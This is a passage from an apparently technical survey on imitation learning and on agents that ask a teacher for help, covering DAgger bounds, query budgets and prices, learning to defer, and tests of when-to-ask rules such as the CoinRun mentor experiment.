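Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use a short calculation to explain how this can go wrong. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and suppose the copy has a probability ε of choosing wrongly at each step, as long as it is in a state the teacher might have reached. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the agent is then lost for the rest of the episode, it loses H − t + 1 points. The expected loss is the sum over all steps,

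Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (H − t + 1),

which is about εH²/2 if mistakes are rare. The table gives the result for one mistake in 10,000 steps.

| Episode length H | Expected loss if the first mistake ruins the rest | Expected loss if each mistake costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3,700 | 1 |

The episode in the second row is ten times longer than in the first, and the loss is almost a hundred times larger. The agent gets lost because the recordings contain only states the teacher reached. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings don't show how to get back from the verge. An agent that drifts there has to guess, and a bad guess may take it even further from anything it has seen.

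### Asking during the agent's own runs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the teacher's answers in the states the agent reaches by itself. Their procedure, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Record some of the teacher's runs and train a policy on them.
2. Let the policy control the agent, and record the states it reaches.
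3. Ask the teacher what they would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on all of it, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the designer keeps the policy that does best in a test. The teacher can also take some actions in early rounds, when the agent would otherwise waste time in states that a better policy would never reach.

The bound depends on how easily the teacher could repair a mistake. Let u be the largest loss from a single wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of runs in which the agent acts for the first t steps and the teacher for the rest. Increasing t by one changes who decides at a single step. This costs nothing if the agent agrees with the teacher there, and at most u if it doesn't. If the agent is wrong on a share ε of the steps in its own runs, adding up all H changes gives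 a total loss of at most

u × H × ε.

Suppose a driver needs about five steps to get back into the lane, so u is 5. With 1,000 steps and a mistake rate of one in 10,000, the loss is at most 0.5 points, compared with 48 in the table. But if a mistake can ruin the whole episode, u is close to H, and the bound is again of order εH².

To make ε small, Ross and colleagues treat each round of training as a round of online learning. The learner chooses a policy, and its loss is that policy's error rate in the states the policy reaches. If the learner's regret is sublinear, its policies make, on average, only slightly more mistakes than the best single policy in the class would make in all the collected states, so at least one of them must be that good. Training takes on the order of uH rounds if each round provides unlimited data, and u²H² rounds if each provides only a few runs. For the driving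 example, that is 5,000 or 25 million rounds.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, cautions that DAgger's bounds do not guarantee good performance with finite data. Even the theorem for a limited number of runs only compares the agent with the best policy in its class. If no policy in the class predicts the teacher well in the states the agent reaches, ε stays large however long training lasts.

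DAgger also requires a lot of work from the teacher, who has to label every state in every run. *TubeDAgger* (2025) describes several variants that ask less often. For example, SafeDAgger uses a safety predictor to decide when to ask, and EnsembleDAgger uses the uncertainty of a group of models. How well these rules work depends on how accurate their estimates are. In HG-DAgger, the teacher decides when to take over and when to return control. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the agent's actions and the teacher's can make a system oscillate, which makes it hard for the teacher to give useful corrections. Longer periods of control avoid this, but they may take the system far from the states where the agent needs help.

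### Whether recordings are enough

Ross and colleagues proved a better bound for DAgger than the usual one for behaviour cloning, but this left open whether behaviour cloning needs more data. Rajaraman and colleagues studied the question for episodes of H steps, with a finite number of states, |S|, and a teacher whose rule may differ at each step. They proved that behaviour cloning with N recorded runs loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N. They also proved that in the worst case no algorithm can improve on this order, even if it can ask the teacher in every state it reaches during N runs of its own.

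In the worst case, some states come up so rarely that the agent never sees them in training. It has to guess what to do when it reaches one, and a wrong guess can ruin the rest of the episode. Asking the teacher about other states doesn't help. This is consistent with DAgger's bound, because u is of order H in such an environment.

Knowing where actions lead helps more than having a live teacher in this worst case. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm for an agent that has an exact model of the environment but doesn't know the rewards. The agent copies the teacher in every recorded state, and elsewhere it chooses actions so that it visits states about as often as the teacher does. For 50 states, episodes of 100 steps and 10,000 recordings, the bound falls from 50 points to 5, ignoring constants.

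Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that copying needs far less data if the agent can use what it learns at one step at all the others. Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class, n the number of recorded runs and R the largest possible reward in a run. If the class contains the teacher's policy, and the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, cloning loses at most on the order of

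R × ln|Π|/n.

Episode length matters only if longer episodes bring more reward. For the 50 states above, with two actions and the same rule at every step, the loss is about 0.35 points instead of 50.

The older analysis measured the share of steps at which the copy is wrong. A share of 1% could mean that 1% of runs are wrong from start to finish, or that nearly every run of 1,000 steps contains a mistake. The second case is the dangerous one, but it is easy to detect because a policy that differs from the teacher in nearly every run will also differ from nearly every recording, so training will rule it out.

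We can make this argument exact for a finite list of deterministic policies. If a policy disagrees with the teacher at some point in a fraction q of the teacher's runs, it fits all n recordings with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With 1,000 policies and 1,000 recordings, there is a 95% chance that every policy that fits all the recordings disagrees with the teacher in at most 1% of the teacher's runs. An agent that follows one of these policies behaves identically to the teacher until their first disagreement, so disagreements occur in the same fraction of the agent's own runs. Even if every run with a disagreement earned nothing, the agent would lose at most 1% of the possible reward, however long the runs are.

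Foster and colleagues also proved that asking a teacher can't improve on this bound in general, even if every mistake loses only one point. Suppose one episode in 100 takes place in an unfamiliar building, where the agent needs to know which of two actions earns a point at each step. There is a 37% chance that the building never comes up in 100 training runs, in which case the agent has to guess when it encounters the building later. If episodes last 1,000 steps, its expected loss is about 1.8 points per episode. A teacher present during training can't prevent this, because the agent has no occasion to ask about the building.

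The bound is weaker for a teacher who chooses at random. In the worst case, the loss then shrinks only as 1/√n, whether or not the learner asks questions, so halving it takes four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. The loss can also depend on the episode length again if the class doesn't contain the teacher's policy. If even the best policy in the class is wrong on a share ε of the steps in the teacher's runs, the loss from those mistakes can be of order R × H × ε, up to the maximum of R.

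In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of reward the copy lost did not grow with the length of the episode. It did grow in a task where the agent had to close brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complicated policy.

### Where a live teacher still helps

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) cites earlier bounds by Swamy and colleagues and concludes that an interactive teacher or a simulator can lead to better policies. Foster and colleagues identify several situations in which an interactive teacher has this effect:

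- The teacher follows unrelated rules at different steps, as in a long checklist. With ten possible rules per step, 100 steps and 10,000 runs, cloning loses about 2.3 points, while a version of DAgger loses about 0.02 if u is 1, ignoring constants and logarithms.
- The teacher's first choice is hard to predict, but it is easy to continue well after any choice. A chess teacher may pick openings for obscure reasons, and an agent can play any sound opening and ask how to continue.
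- The teacher also tells the agent how much worse the other actions would be. In one example, this helps greatly if the agent can ask in its own states, but not if the information comes only with recordings.
- Some state that the teacher never visits would reveal the teacher's whole policy. An agent that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs, but DAgger has no reason to go.

A live teacher also looks better if we count individual answers instead of whole runs. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) analysed a version of DAgger that asks about only one randomly chosen state per run. States in the same run are similar, so 1,000 answers from 1,000 runs can be more informative than 1,000 from a single run. After N answers, the loss is at most on the order of u × H × ln|Π|/N, compared with R × H × ln|Π|/N after recording N decisions in complete runs.

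For episodes of 1,000 steps worth one point each, with u = 5, 1,000 policies and 100,000 answers, these bounds are about 0.35 points for asking and 69 for cloning. Asking is therefore better as long as an answer takes the teacher less than about 200 times as much effort as a recorded decision. In tests on four simulated robots, asking matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labelled states.

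These savings require more experience, though. The agent has to start 100,000 runs to get 100,000 answers, while 100 runs by the teacher produce the same number of recorded decisions. Li and Zhang assume that the agent's runs are no burden, which is reasonable in a simulator but not for a robot that someone has to pick up after each fall.

Their paper also includes an environment in which recordings and questions work much better together than separately. The teacher usually drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action makes the agent fall and stay down until the episode ends. The teacher occasionally moves onto a safe slope. A wrong action there leads to a rest area that the teacher never enters, so an agent can't learn from the recordings how to leave it. An agent that only asks questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the edge.

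The best agent first learns the edge from recordings and then asks the teacher in the rest area. With S states, about S/H recorded runs and a constant number of questions are enough for it to match the teacher exactly. An agent that uses only recordings can still lose a fixed share of the reward after a number of runs proportional to S, and so can an agent that only asks questions, even after a number of questions proportional to H × S.

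### A few questions in place of an enormous search

The combination lock has a counterpart in reinforcement learning with many states. Suppose the designer describes each state by d known numbers, called features, and the best value achievable from a state is a weighted sum of its features. The agent then only needs to find the d weights. But in some environments, every algorithm without a teacher needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with d or H, even with a simulator.

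Amortila, Jiang and colleagues, in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets*, showed at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 that a few questions remove this difficulty. They assume that the value of the teacher's policy, which doesn't have to be optimal, is a weighted sum of the features. The agent sees its rewards and can return to the previous state after every step. Write φ(s) for the features of state s and θ for the unknown weights. If the teacher's action in s earns r on average and leads to a next state s′, then

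φ(s) · θ = r + E[φ(s′)] · θ,

where E is the average over the possible next states. The agent can estimate r and E[φ(s′)] by trying the action repeatedly, so each answer gives it one linear equation for θ.

The agent starts with an optimistic guess, the weights that give the highest value at the start among all those that fit the teacher's answers so far. In each state, it takes an action that satisfies the equation under this guess, if there is one. If there isn't, the guess must be wrong, so the agent asks the teacher and adds the new equation. The guess satisfied all the earlier equations but not this one, so the new equation can't follow from them. With exact measurements, the agent asks at most d + 1 times.

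If the agent completes enough runs without finding a contradiction, its policy earns nearly as much as the guess predicted. Because the guess was optimistic, the policy also earns nearly as much as the teacher, or more.

With measurement errors, the agent asks on the order of d × ln(B/ε) questions, where d is the number of features, B limits the size of the weights and ε is the acceptable loss. This number doesn't depend on the episode length H, but the agent also needs on the order of d²H⁵|A|B⁴/ε⁴ steps of exploration, where |A| is the number of actions. For ten features, 100 steps per episode, four actions, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and other logarithms, the agent asks roughly 23 questions and takes 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. If episodes are ten times longer, the number of questions stays the same but the agent takes 100,000 times as many steps. The theorem reduces the search from exponential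 to polynomial, but the agent would still need far too many steps for a physical robot.

Amortila and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with a polynomial amount of exploration needs at least about √d questions in some environments. If the teacher's policy is linear in the features but its value is not, the minimum is of order d. In their construction, the agent has to find a hidden string of bits, and each answer reveals only one bit. Nobody has closed the gap between √d and d for linear values.

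### Learning from correct answers

The bounds for cloning and DAgger require a class of policies that includes the teacher's policy or one close to it. This condition can be hard to meet when many actions are equally good. For example, a maths problem may have millions of correct solutions, and predicting which one a teacher will write is much harder than recognising a correct one.

*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes an assumption about the rewards instead. The agent has a finite list of rules for judging answers, and one of them is true. It sees m questions, each with one answer from the teacher, and never receives a reward. Each question is a single step that doesn't affect later questions.

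If the teacher's answers are always correct, a simple weighting scheme shows why a few examples can be enough. The agent starts by giving every rule the same weight, and it answers each question with the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the teacher's answer, it doubles the weight of each rule that accepts only the teacher's answer and drops each rule that accepts only its own. The total weight never grows, because the rules accepting the agent's answer had at least as much weight as those accepting the teacher's. But the true rule's weight, which can't exceed the total, doubles every time the agent is wrong. With a million rules, the agent can therefore make at most 19 mistakes, even though nobody tells it when it has made one.

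Joshi and colleagues prove that the error rate is of order ln|R|/m, where |R| is the number of rules. For an imperfect teacher whose average reward is Δ below the best possible, the agent falls short of the teacher by at most on the order of

√(Δ × ln|R|/m) + ln|R|/m.

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants, this is about 0.14 percentage points for a perfect teacher and 1.3 for one who gets 10% of the answers wrong. They also show that the standard method, which fits a model to make the teacher's answers as likely as possible, can fail under the same assumption.

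### When a mistake can be fatal

If a wrong action in the 20-state chain destroys the agent instead of sending it back, the agent can't learn from past failures because it doesn't survive the first one. The teacher's 20 answers still get it through if each one comes before the agent acts.

DAgger's teacher labels the states only after the agent completes a run, which is too late to prevent a mistake that can't be undone. Its bound also loses its advantage over copying if an early mistake can lose all the remaining reward, because u is then close to H. The method of Azar and colleagues has to try the advised policies to find out which is best, and one of them may be fatal. The agent of Amortila and colleagues tries every action in every state it visits. Even its finished policy does this before each decision, so it can't work without resets. Whether a similar result holds for an agent without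 resets is an open problem.

Joshi and colleagues' bound limits how often the agent is wrong but not how much harm a wrong answer does. An agent that answers 10,000 questions with an error rate of 0.14% will give about 14 wrong answers, any of which could be fatal.

Copying from recordings keeps its guarantee in environments with traps because the agent takes no risks during training. The bound of Foster and colleagues limits the chance that a run ever departs from what the teacher would do. However, each recording has to be as long as the run the agent will face. For 1,000 candidate policies and a 1% chance of any departure, the agent needs about 1,000 recordings by the calculation above. If it has to work for a year without a reset, the teacher has to record about 1,000 years of work.

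## Set a budget or a price for questions

A designer who uses a live teacher has to decide how much of the teacher's time the agent may take up. One option is a budget, which lets the agent ask at most k questions in the whole run. The other is a price, which counts each question as a loss of c points. The agent then tries to minimise

regret + c × number of questions.

### Budgets and implied prices

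A budget suits a teacher whose time is fixed. If a radiologist has set aside two hours a week for the agent, asking fewer questions saves nothing, and the agent can't get a third hour at any price. When the teacher charges per answer or has other useful work to do, a price is more suitable. The agent can then ask more questions in a difficult month and fewer in an easy one.

To set a price, the designer must measure reward and the teacher's time in the same unit. This is easy for an agent that earns money. If a point is worth a dollar, and each answer takes two minutes of an employee who earns $30 an hour, the price c of a question is 1 point. It is much harder if the reward measures patients' health.

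For this reason, some researchers, including Plaut and colleagues, keep the two numbers separate. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that sends each request to one of several language models and can evaluate only some of the responses. The paper limits the number of evaluations instead of subtracting their cost from the reward, because the right trade-off isn't clear in advance.

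Separate bounds on regret and the number of questions also cover every fixed price c per question. If both grow more slowly than T, so does regret plus c times the number of questions.

The designer still has to choose the algorithm's settings, and each choice implies how many questions it is worth asking to avoid a disaster. For the warehouse robot that observes the tilt of its load, one setting allowed a total danger of 0.22 with 22,000 questions, and another allowed 0.023 with 110,000. If we treat these bounds as the actual values, the second setting uses 88,000 more questions to make a disaster about 20 percentage points less likely. It is worth choosing only if avoiding a disaster is worth at least about 450,000 questions.

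### Best-action queries

Researchers know the tradeoff between questions and regret most precisely for multi-armed bandits, where choices have no later effects. In *Multi-Armed Bandits With Best-Action Queries* (Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), the agent chooses among n actions in each round and can ask a teacher up to k questions. When asked, the teacher names the action that would earn the most in the current round. Otherwise, the agent sees only the reward of the action it took. Regret is how much less the agent earns than it would have by repeating the best single action in every round.

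Suppose the rewards are independent across rounds and actions. In the worst case, regret is then at least of order

min(Tn/k, √(n(T − k))),

as long as k is at most a certain fixed fraction of T. Bacchiocchi and colleagues also give an algorithm whose regret is at most of order min(nT ln T/k, √(nT ln T)), so the two bounds match apart from logarithms.

The table applies the first formula to ten actions and a million rounds, ignoring constants.

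| Questions k | Regret | Total at a price of 0.01 | Total at a price of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,160 | 3,160 | 3,160 |
| 1,000 | 3,160 | 3,170 | 3,260 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 |
| 31,600 | 316 | 632 | 3,480 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 |

The first 3,200 or so questions don't change the regret rate, because Tn/k is still larger than √(nT). After that, asking ten times as many questions cuts the regret to a tenth. At a price of 0.01 per question, the lowest total of regret plus the price of questions is about 630, with 31,600 questions.

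In general, the sum nT/k + ck is smallest at k = √(nT/c), where it equals 2√(cnT). Regret without questions is √(nT), so asking lowers the total only if 2√c is below 1. The price c must therefore be below 0.25, however many actions or rounds there are. This limit depends on constants that the calculation leaves out. If regret with questions were 2nT/k, for example, the limit would be 0.125.

The same formula gives the price that corresponds to a budget. With a budget of k questions, one more question lowers the regret by about nT/k², which is 0.1 points for k = 10,000. If the price of a question is lower than this, the designer should consider a larger budget.

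### When these questions help

Bacchiocchi and colleagues use a very simple algorithm, which asks the teacher in the first k rounds and takes the action the teacher names, but doesn't learn from the answers. It then starts a standard bandit algorithm that learns faster when rewards vary little. If rewards vary a lot, the agent earns much more each time it asks than it would from any fixed action, and if they vary little, it can learn the best action quickly by itself.

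For example, suppose each of two actions earns 1 or 0 points on its own fair coin toss. Any fixed action earns 0.5 points per round on average. The teacher's choice earns 0.75, because it earns 0 only when both actions would. At a price of 0.01 points per question, the agent should ask in every round, gaining 0.24 points per round over a fixed action. Under the worst-case formula, it would stop after about 14,000 questions.

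The hardest cases have rewards that are nearly always high. In such a case with two actions, a million rounds and 31,600 questions, each action would earn 1 point in all but about one round in 1,000, and their average rewards would differ by about 0.00003. A question rarely improves the reward, and a million rounds are barely enough to tell which action is better.

Questions help far less if the rewards of different actions are correlated. With k questions in T rounds, regret is then at least of order √(T − k) in the worst case. Asking 500,000 questions in a million rounds would lower √(T − k) from 1,000 to only about 700. In the proof, a coin toss determines which of two actions is best in each round. One action is better overall because it earns nearly as much as the best action in the rounds where it isn't the best, while the other earns noticeably less in such rounds. The teacher names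 only the best action, so the learner can't tell from the answers what the other action would have earned.

An agent that sees the rewards of all actions after every round doesn't have this problem. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries*, Russo, Celli and colleagues (2024) proved that such an agent's best possible regret is of order min(√T, T/k). According to Bacchiocchi and colleagues, this bound also holds for correlated rewards.

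These results don't directly apply to most human teachers. A doctor may know which drug works best on average, but not which one will work for this patient. If a single action is always best and the teacher names it, one question is enough. The model also has no traps, so asking questions improves ordinary reward but doesn't prevent disasters.

### Paying to see the result

An agent can also pay for feedback after it acts. In bandits with paid observations, it pays c points each time it observes how well an action did. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (2024) attributes this problem to Seldin and colleagues and defines the goal as minimising regret plus the cost of observations.

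A short calculation gives the growth rate. After m observations, the agent's estimates are off by about 1/√m, and this error costs about as much in each of T rounds. The total is therefore about

T/√m + cm.

The best m is proportional to (T/c)^(2/3), which gives a total of order c^(1/3) × T^(2/3). If the price c of an observation rises eightfold, the total only doubles, because the agent makes fewer observations.

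Suppose now that the agent faces d unrelated kinds of situation, with K actions in each. Each kind comes up about T/d times and costs (cK)^(1/3) × (T/d)^(2/3). Adding them up gives

(cKd)^(1/3) × T^(2/3).

*Best-of-Both Worlds for linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (2025) shows that this rate is the best possible, up to logarithms.

Wei and colleagues use a budget of m evaluations for their language-model service. If each request is described by d numbers and each evaluation covers every model's response, their regret bound is of order dT/√m. If each evaluation covers only the response that the service used, the bound is √K times larger, where K is the number of models. At regular intervals, the service selects the most informative of all earlier requests for evaluation.

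Doing all m evaluations at the start would only about halve the total error. With evenly spaced evaluations, the service has mt/T of them after t requests, so its error is about √(T/(mt)). These errors add up to about 2T/√m over the run. If all m evaluations were available from the first request, the total would be T/√m. Early evaluations also can't cover kinds of request that haven't arrived yet.

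In a simulation with six models and 60,000 requests, regret fell as follows:

| Evaluations | Regret if each covers all models | Regret if each covers one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 |

By the formula, 20 times as many evaluations should reduce regret by a factor of about 4.5. The actual factors were about 9 and 2.3. In the last column, looking back through earlier requests gave lower regret than always evaluating the current request, which gave 2,091 with the largest budget. The two methods did about equally well when each evaluation covered all models.

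Since these evaluations come after the action, they can't prevent a fatal mistake.

### Deciding whether one question is worth its price

A total budget doesn't tell the agent which questions to ask. The natural rule is to ask when the answer is worth more than its price, but the value of an answer is hard to calculate. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that pay to see their rewards. They write that calculating the long-term value of this information is intractable even in bandits, so their agents rely on rules of thumb.

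An answer is useful only if it might change a decision. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) gives two examples in which an agent knows where its actions lead but not what rewards they bring. In the first, the agent has no choice until it reaches a fork at the end of the path. It should pay to see only the rewards at the fork, because it can't avoid the earlier ones. In the second, the fork comes first, and every reward along either branch could affect the choice.

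Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to ask. An agent may be unsure how much each action will earn but sure which is best. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan, 2026) instead estimates how much an answer would improve the agent's decision. The teacher in this paper is a language model that can give wrong answers.

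Before asking, the agent predicts the possible answers and works out what it would do after each. Suppose it plans to turn left. It estimates a 30% chance that the teacher will say "right", and that turning right would then earn 0.2 points more than turning left. If it would turn left after any other answer, asking is worth 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 points.

Write v for this estimate, β for the confidence width (the largest likely error in v) and c for the price. The agent asks if

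v − β ≥ c

and it still has questions left in its budget. With β = 0.02 and c = 0.03, it asks, because 0.04 is more than 0.03. With β = 0.04, it doesn't.

Shihab and colleagues prove that if every estimate is within β of the true value, the agent never asks a question worth less than its price. It may miss a worthwhile question, but only when the estimate v is below c + β. The true value is then below c + 2β, so the missed gain is less than 2β. In the second case above, the true value could be as high as 0.10, in which case the agent would miss a gain of 0.07. The missed gains add up to a total loss of at most twice the sum of the confidence widths, as long as the budget lasts.

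The theorem compares the agent with a short-sighted rule that is given the true value of each answer for the current decision and its planned continuation. Shihab and colleagues warn that the theorem "does not bound end-to-end return regret". The rule can do very badly if an early answer would change what the agent learns later, or if asking now uses up a question that the agent will need more later.

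### What the tests of the rule found

Shihab and colleagues tested the rule in two simple navigation tasks, using language models of two sizes as the teacher. The table gives the results for the smaller model, averaged over 20 runs of 60 episodes.

| Method | Return, task 1 | Questions | Return, task 2 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always ask | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
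| Ask when uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| Ask when the estimated value is high enough | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

In the first task, the rule did better than never asking, using about 2% as many questions as always asking. In the second, it didn't improve the return. Always asking was harmful in both tasks because the agent kept replacing its own decisions, which were improving, with poor advice.

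The tests give little evidence that the rule chooses the right moments to ask. An agent that asked the same number of questions at random moments did worse in only one of the four combinations of task and teacher. One that asked them all early did about as well in every combination. The benefit may come mostly from asking a small number of questions in a task where advice is useful.

The theorem also doesn't cover the confidence widths used in these successful tests, which were about 0.002 or 0.003. The theorem supports a width of 2.14, which was so large that the agent never asked. For decisions where the estimated value was positive, the error fell within the smaller widths only 47% of the time, against a target of 90%. Calibrating separately for such decisions raised this to 85%.

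The price controlled how many questions the agent asked. In the first task, it asked 4.16 per episode at a price of zero, 0.56 at a price of 0.01, and none at 0.05. A designer who can't justify a particular price can run the agent in simulation at several prices and compare the results.

### Why a short-sighted rule asks too little early on

An answer can remain useful long after the decision that prompted it. Suppose a delivery robot passes the same junction 1,000 times and loses 0.05 points each time it chooses for itself. It loses 0.2 points each time it asks a question, and the answer is right 80% of the time. For a single visit, the answer is worth 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 points, which is less than the 0.2 points lost by asking. A robot that considers only the current visit therefore never asks, and loses 50 points over the run.

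Shihab and colleagues give a formula that counts the later visits. Let η be the probability that the answer is good, g the loss per visit without it, ε the loss per visit with it, and m the number of visits at which the agent uses it. The net value of the question is at least

η × m × (g − ε) − c.

For the robot, this is 39.8 points at the first visit, if a good answer removes the whole loss. The robot needs five visits to recover the points it loses by asking. The same answer is worth less later in a run, and if the robot first considers asking with only four visits left, it is better off not asking.

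The formula assumes that the agent's action doesn't change how often the situation comes up again. If the first answer is wrong, asking again may not help, because a language model tends to repeat its mistake.

An early answer can also make later questions unnecessary. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) studies a model that produces a sequence, such as the words of a summary, and can defer single words to a stronger model. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a wrong word and 0.3 for a question. The model has a 20% chance of getting the first word wrong, and if it does, it has to ask about the next nine words, which adds 2.7 points. Asking about the first word saves an average of 0.2 points on that word and 0.54 points in later questions. The total of 0.74 exceeds the 0.3-point penalty for asking, although the 0.2 alone would not.

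Rayan and Tewari's training method can still miss such cases. Its loss for each word compares the error in that word with the price of asking about it, so the later savings count only if the designer builds them into the loss. They prove that, with unlimited data, training finds the best deferral rule for this loss. With n examples, the error bound is the sum of a term that depends on how rich the class of possible rules is and a term that shrinks as 1/√n.

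In their second method, the model starts the sequence and the teacher completes it. This suits a teacher such as a route-planning program that can complete a partial route but can't name just the next city. In tests on route planning and news summaries, both methods gave a better tradeoff between cost and accuracy than deferring whole sequences.

### Deferring before it is too late

A rule based only on immediate results can also defer too late. If two treatments work equally well this week but one prevents a cure next month, the rule gives the agent no reason to call a doctor now.

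Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, compare deferring now with deciding alone for one more step. Both options allow for deferring again later. The agent uses records of clinicians' decisions to estimate many possible versions of how patients respond. It then works backwards from the last step, because the value of waiting depends on when it would defer later. It defers if

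P(value of deferring now − c > value of waiting) > τ,

where P is the share of the possible versions in which the inequality holds. Suppose c is 0.05 and τ is 0.5. If deferring now improves the outcome by more than 0.05 in 60 of 100 versions, the agent defers.

The price c sets how large an improvement must be to justify the clinician's time, and the threshold τ sets how likely that improvement must be. Joshi and colleagues recommend that medical experts choose c and set it lower for critical care than for chronic illness. In their tests, the method gave better long-term outcomes for a given number of deferrals.

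Their agent follows a fixed policy and doesn't learn from the clinician's choices while it works. The rule therefore accounts for the future effects of a treatment, but not for the later questions that an answer could make unnecessary.

With a fixed budget, an agent following a short-sighted rule can also ask too many questions early on. In one of Shihab and colleagues' tests, the goal moved partway through the run, after the agent had used almost all its questions. A designer can reserve some questions for later, or raise the price whenever the agent uses its budget faster than planned.

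### Buying an answer without obeying it

A wrong answer can be worth buying if the agent can correct it. Suppose an agent predicts tomorrow's temperature and loses points equal to the square of its error. Its own forecasts are usually off by 3 degrees, so it usually loses 9 points. Another forecaster is always exactly 4 degrees too high and charges 1 point. An agent that had to use this forecast unchanged would lose 16 + 1 = 17 points, so it would never buy it. An agent that subtracts 4 degrees first loses only the 1-point fee.

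*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn such corrections. In each round, the agent either uses its own prediction or chooses a teacher and a correction rule before seeing the teacher's answer. It learns the true outcome in every round, but it sees a teacher's answer only if it pays for it.

The first answers the agent buys look bad because it hasn't yet learned how to correct them. In the temperature example, it might pay 17 points once or twice, conclude that the forecaster is useless, and stop buying forecasts. It would then never learn to subtract 4 degrees from them.

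The algorithm therefore makes an allowance for what it doesn't know. It buys an answer if

own expected loss − expected loss after correction − fee + allowance

is above zero. Montreuil and colleagues show that the total extra loss from unfinished corrections grows only logarithmically with the number of purchases. They use this bound to set the allowance and to give less weight to uncertain early results.

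With high probability, the regret is of order √T × log(T + 1) relative to an ideal agent that knows all the probabilities but must also choose its teacher and correction before seeing the answer. The theorem assumes that errors are bounded, one fixed model describes the best corrections, and expected losses are linear in known features. It also requires that buying an answer not affect the outcome, which is true of weather forecasts but not of advice that changes where a robot goes.

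In tests on one artificial and three temperature data sets, the method had lower total costs than seven methods that use teachers' answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, Germany, for example, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the seven. The agent asked a teacher in every scored round of the Jena test, so the gain there came from correcting answers and choosing between teachers, not from knowing when to ask.

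In a second test on the Jena data, the price rose in six steps, up to 50 times the original. The share of rounds in which the agent bought an answer fell from 96% to 0.1%, and its cost rose from 3.71 to 4.17. The agent had the lowest cost at every price, though three of the other methods were within 0.01 of it at the highest price. Montreuil and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings by how well they performed on separate data, not by the theorem's formula, so the guarantee doesn't cover the tested versions.

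The agent makes mistakes with a correction before learning it, and in this model each mistake loses only a limited number of points. If there are traps, the agent needs a separate rule for when it may depart from an answer, such as the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues.

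## Test the agent and its assumptions

Each theorem assumes something that a trained neural network may not provide. For example, the distance rule of Plaut and colleagues needs exact distances between states, and Kosoy's algorithm needs a list of environments that includes the true one. An agent built from neural networks usually has neither. It estimates how unfamiliar or uncertain a situation is, and nobody has proved that the estimate is right. The designer therefore has to test the agent, preferably in a simulator, where a disaster harms nobody.

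### A test procedure

1. Compare the asking rule with random asking. Measure the share of steps on which the agent asks, then run a copy that asks equally often at random moments. If the copy does just as well, the rule is not choosing useful moments.
2. Plot questions against unfamiliarity. Give a warehouse robot heavier and heavier loads, for example, and record how often it asks at each weight. Measure unfamiliarity by what you changed, not by the agent's own score, because a faulty score would make the plot look fine.
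3. Move the agent to changed environments. Change what it sees, where its actions lead and where its goal is, one at a time. In each run, note whether the first question came before the first mistake.
4. Replace the teacher with a worse one. Put known mistakes into the answers and check whether the agent repeats them when it acts alone.
5. Count the harm that occurred without a question. For each harmful event, check whether the agent asked while there was still time to prevent it.

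The results point to different failed assumptions:

| What happens in the test | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The agent makes confident mistakes far from its past data | Its measure of unfamiliarity is wrong |
| Questions never become rarer | The detector keeps raising false alarms, or the teacher's answers fit no policy in the class |
| The agent asks only after the damage | Its uncertainty responds to the consequences of a change, not to the change itself |
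| The agent repeats a teacher's slip | The teacher is less safe than the theorem requires |

### Random asking is hard to beat

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports the first of these tests, which used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. In the test it could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running right. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, served as the teacher. The researchers ran each rule for when to ask on 1,000 levels and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent asked for help, so they didn't need to choose a penalty for asking.

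Five rules made the agent ask when it was unsure which action to take. Two others used Deep SVDD, a detector that learns what normal data look like and gives unusual inputs a higher score. One applied it to the raw image and the other to the agent's internal features. All seven rules did better than never asking, but asking at random clearly beat the first five and did about as well as the two that used Deep SVDD.

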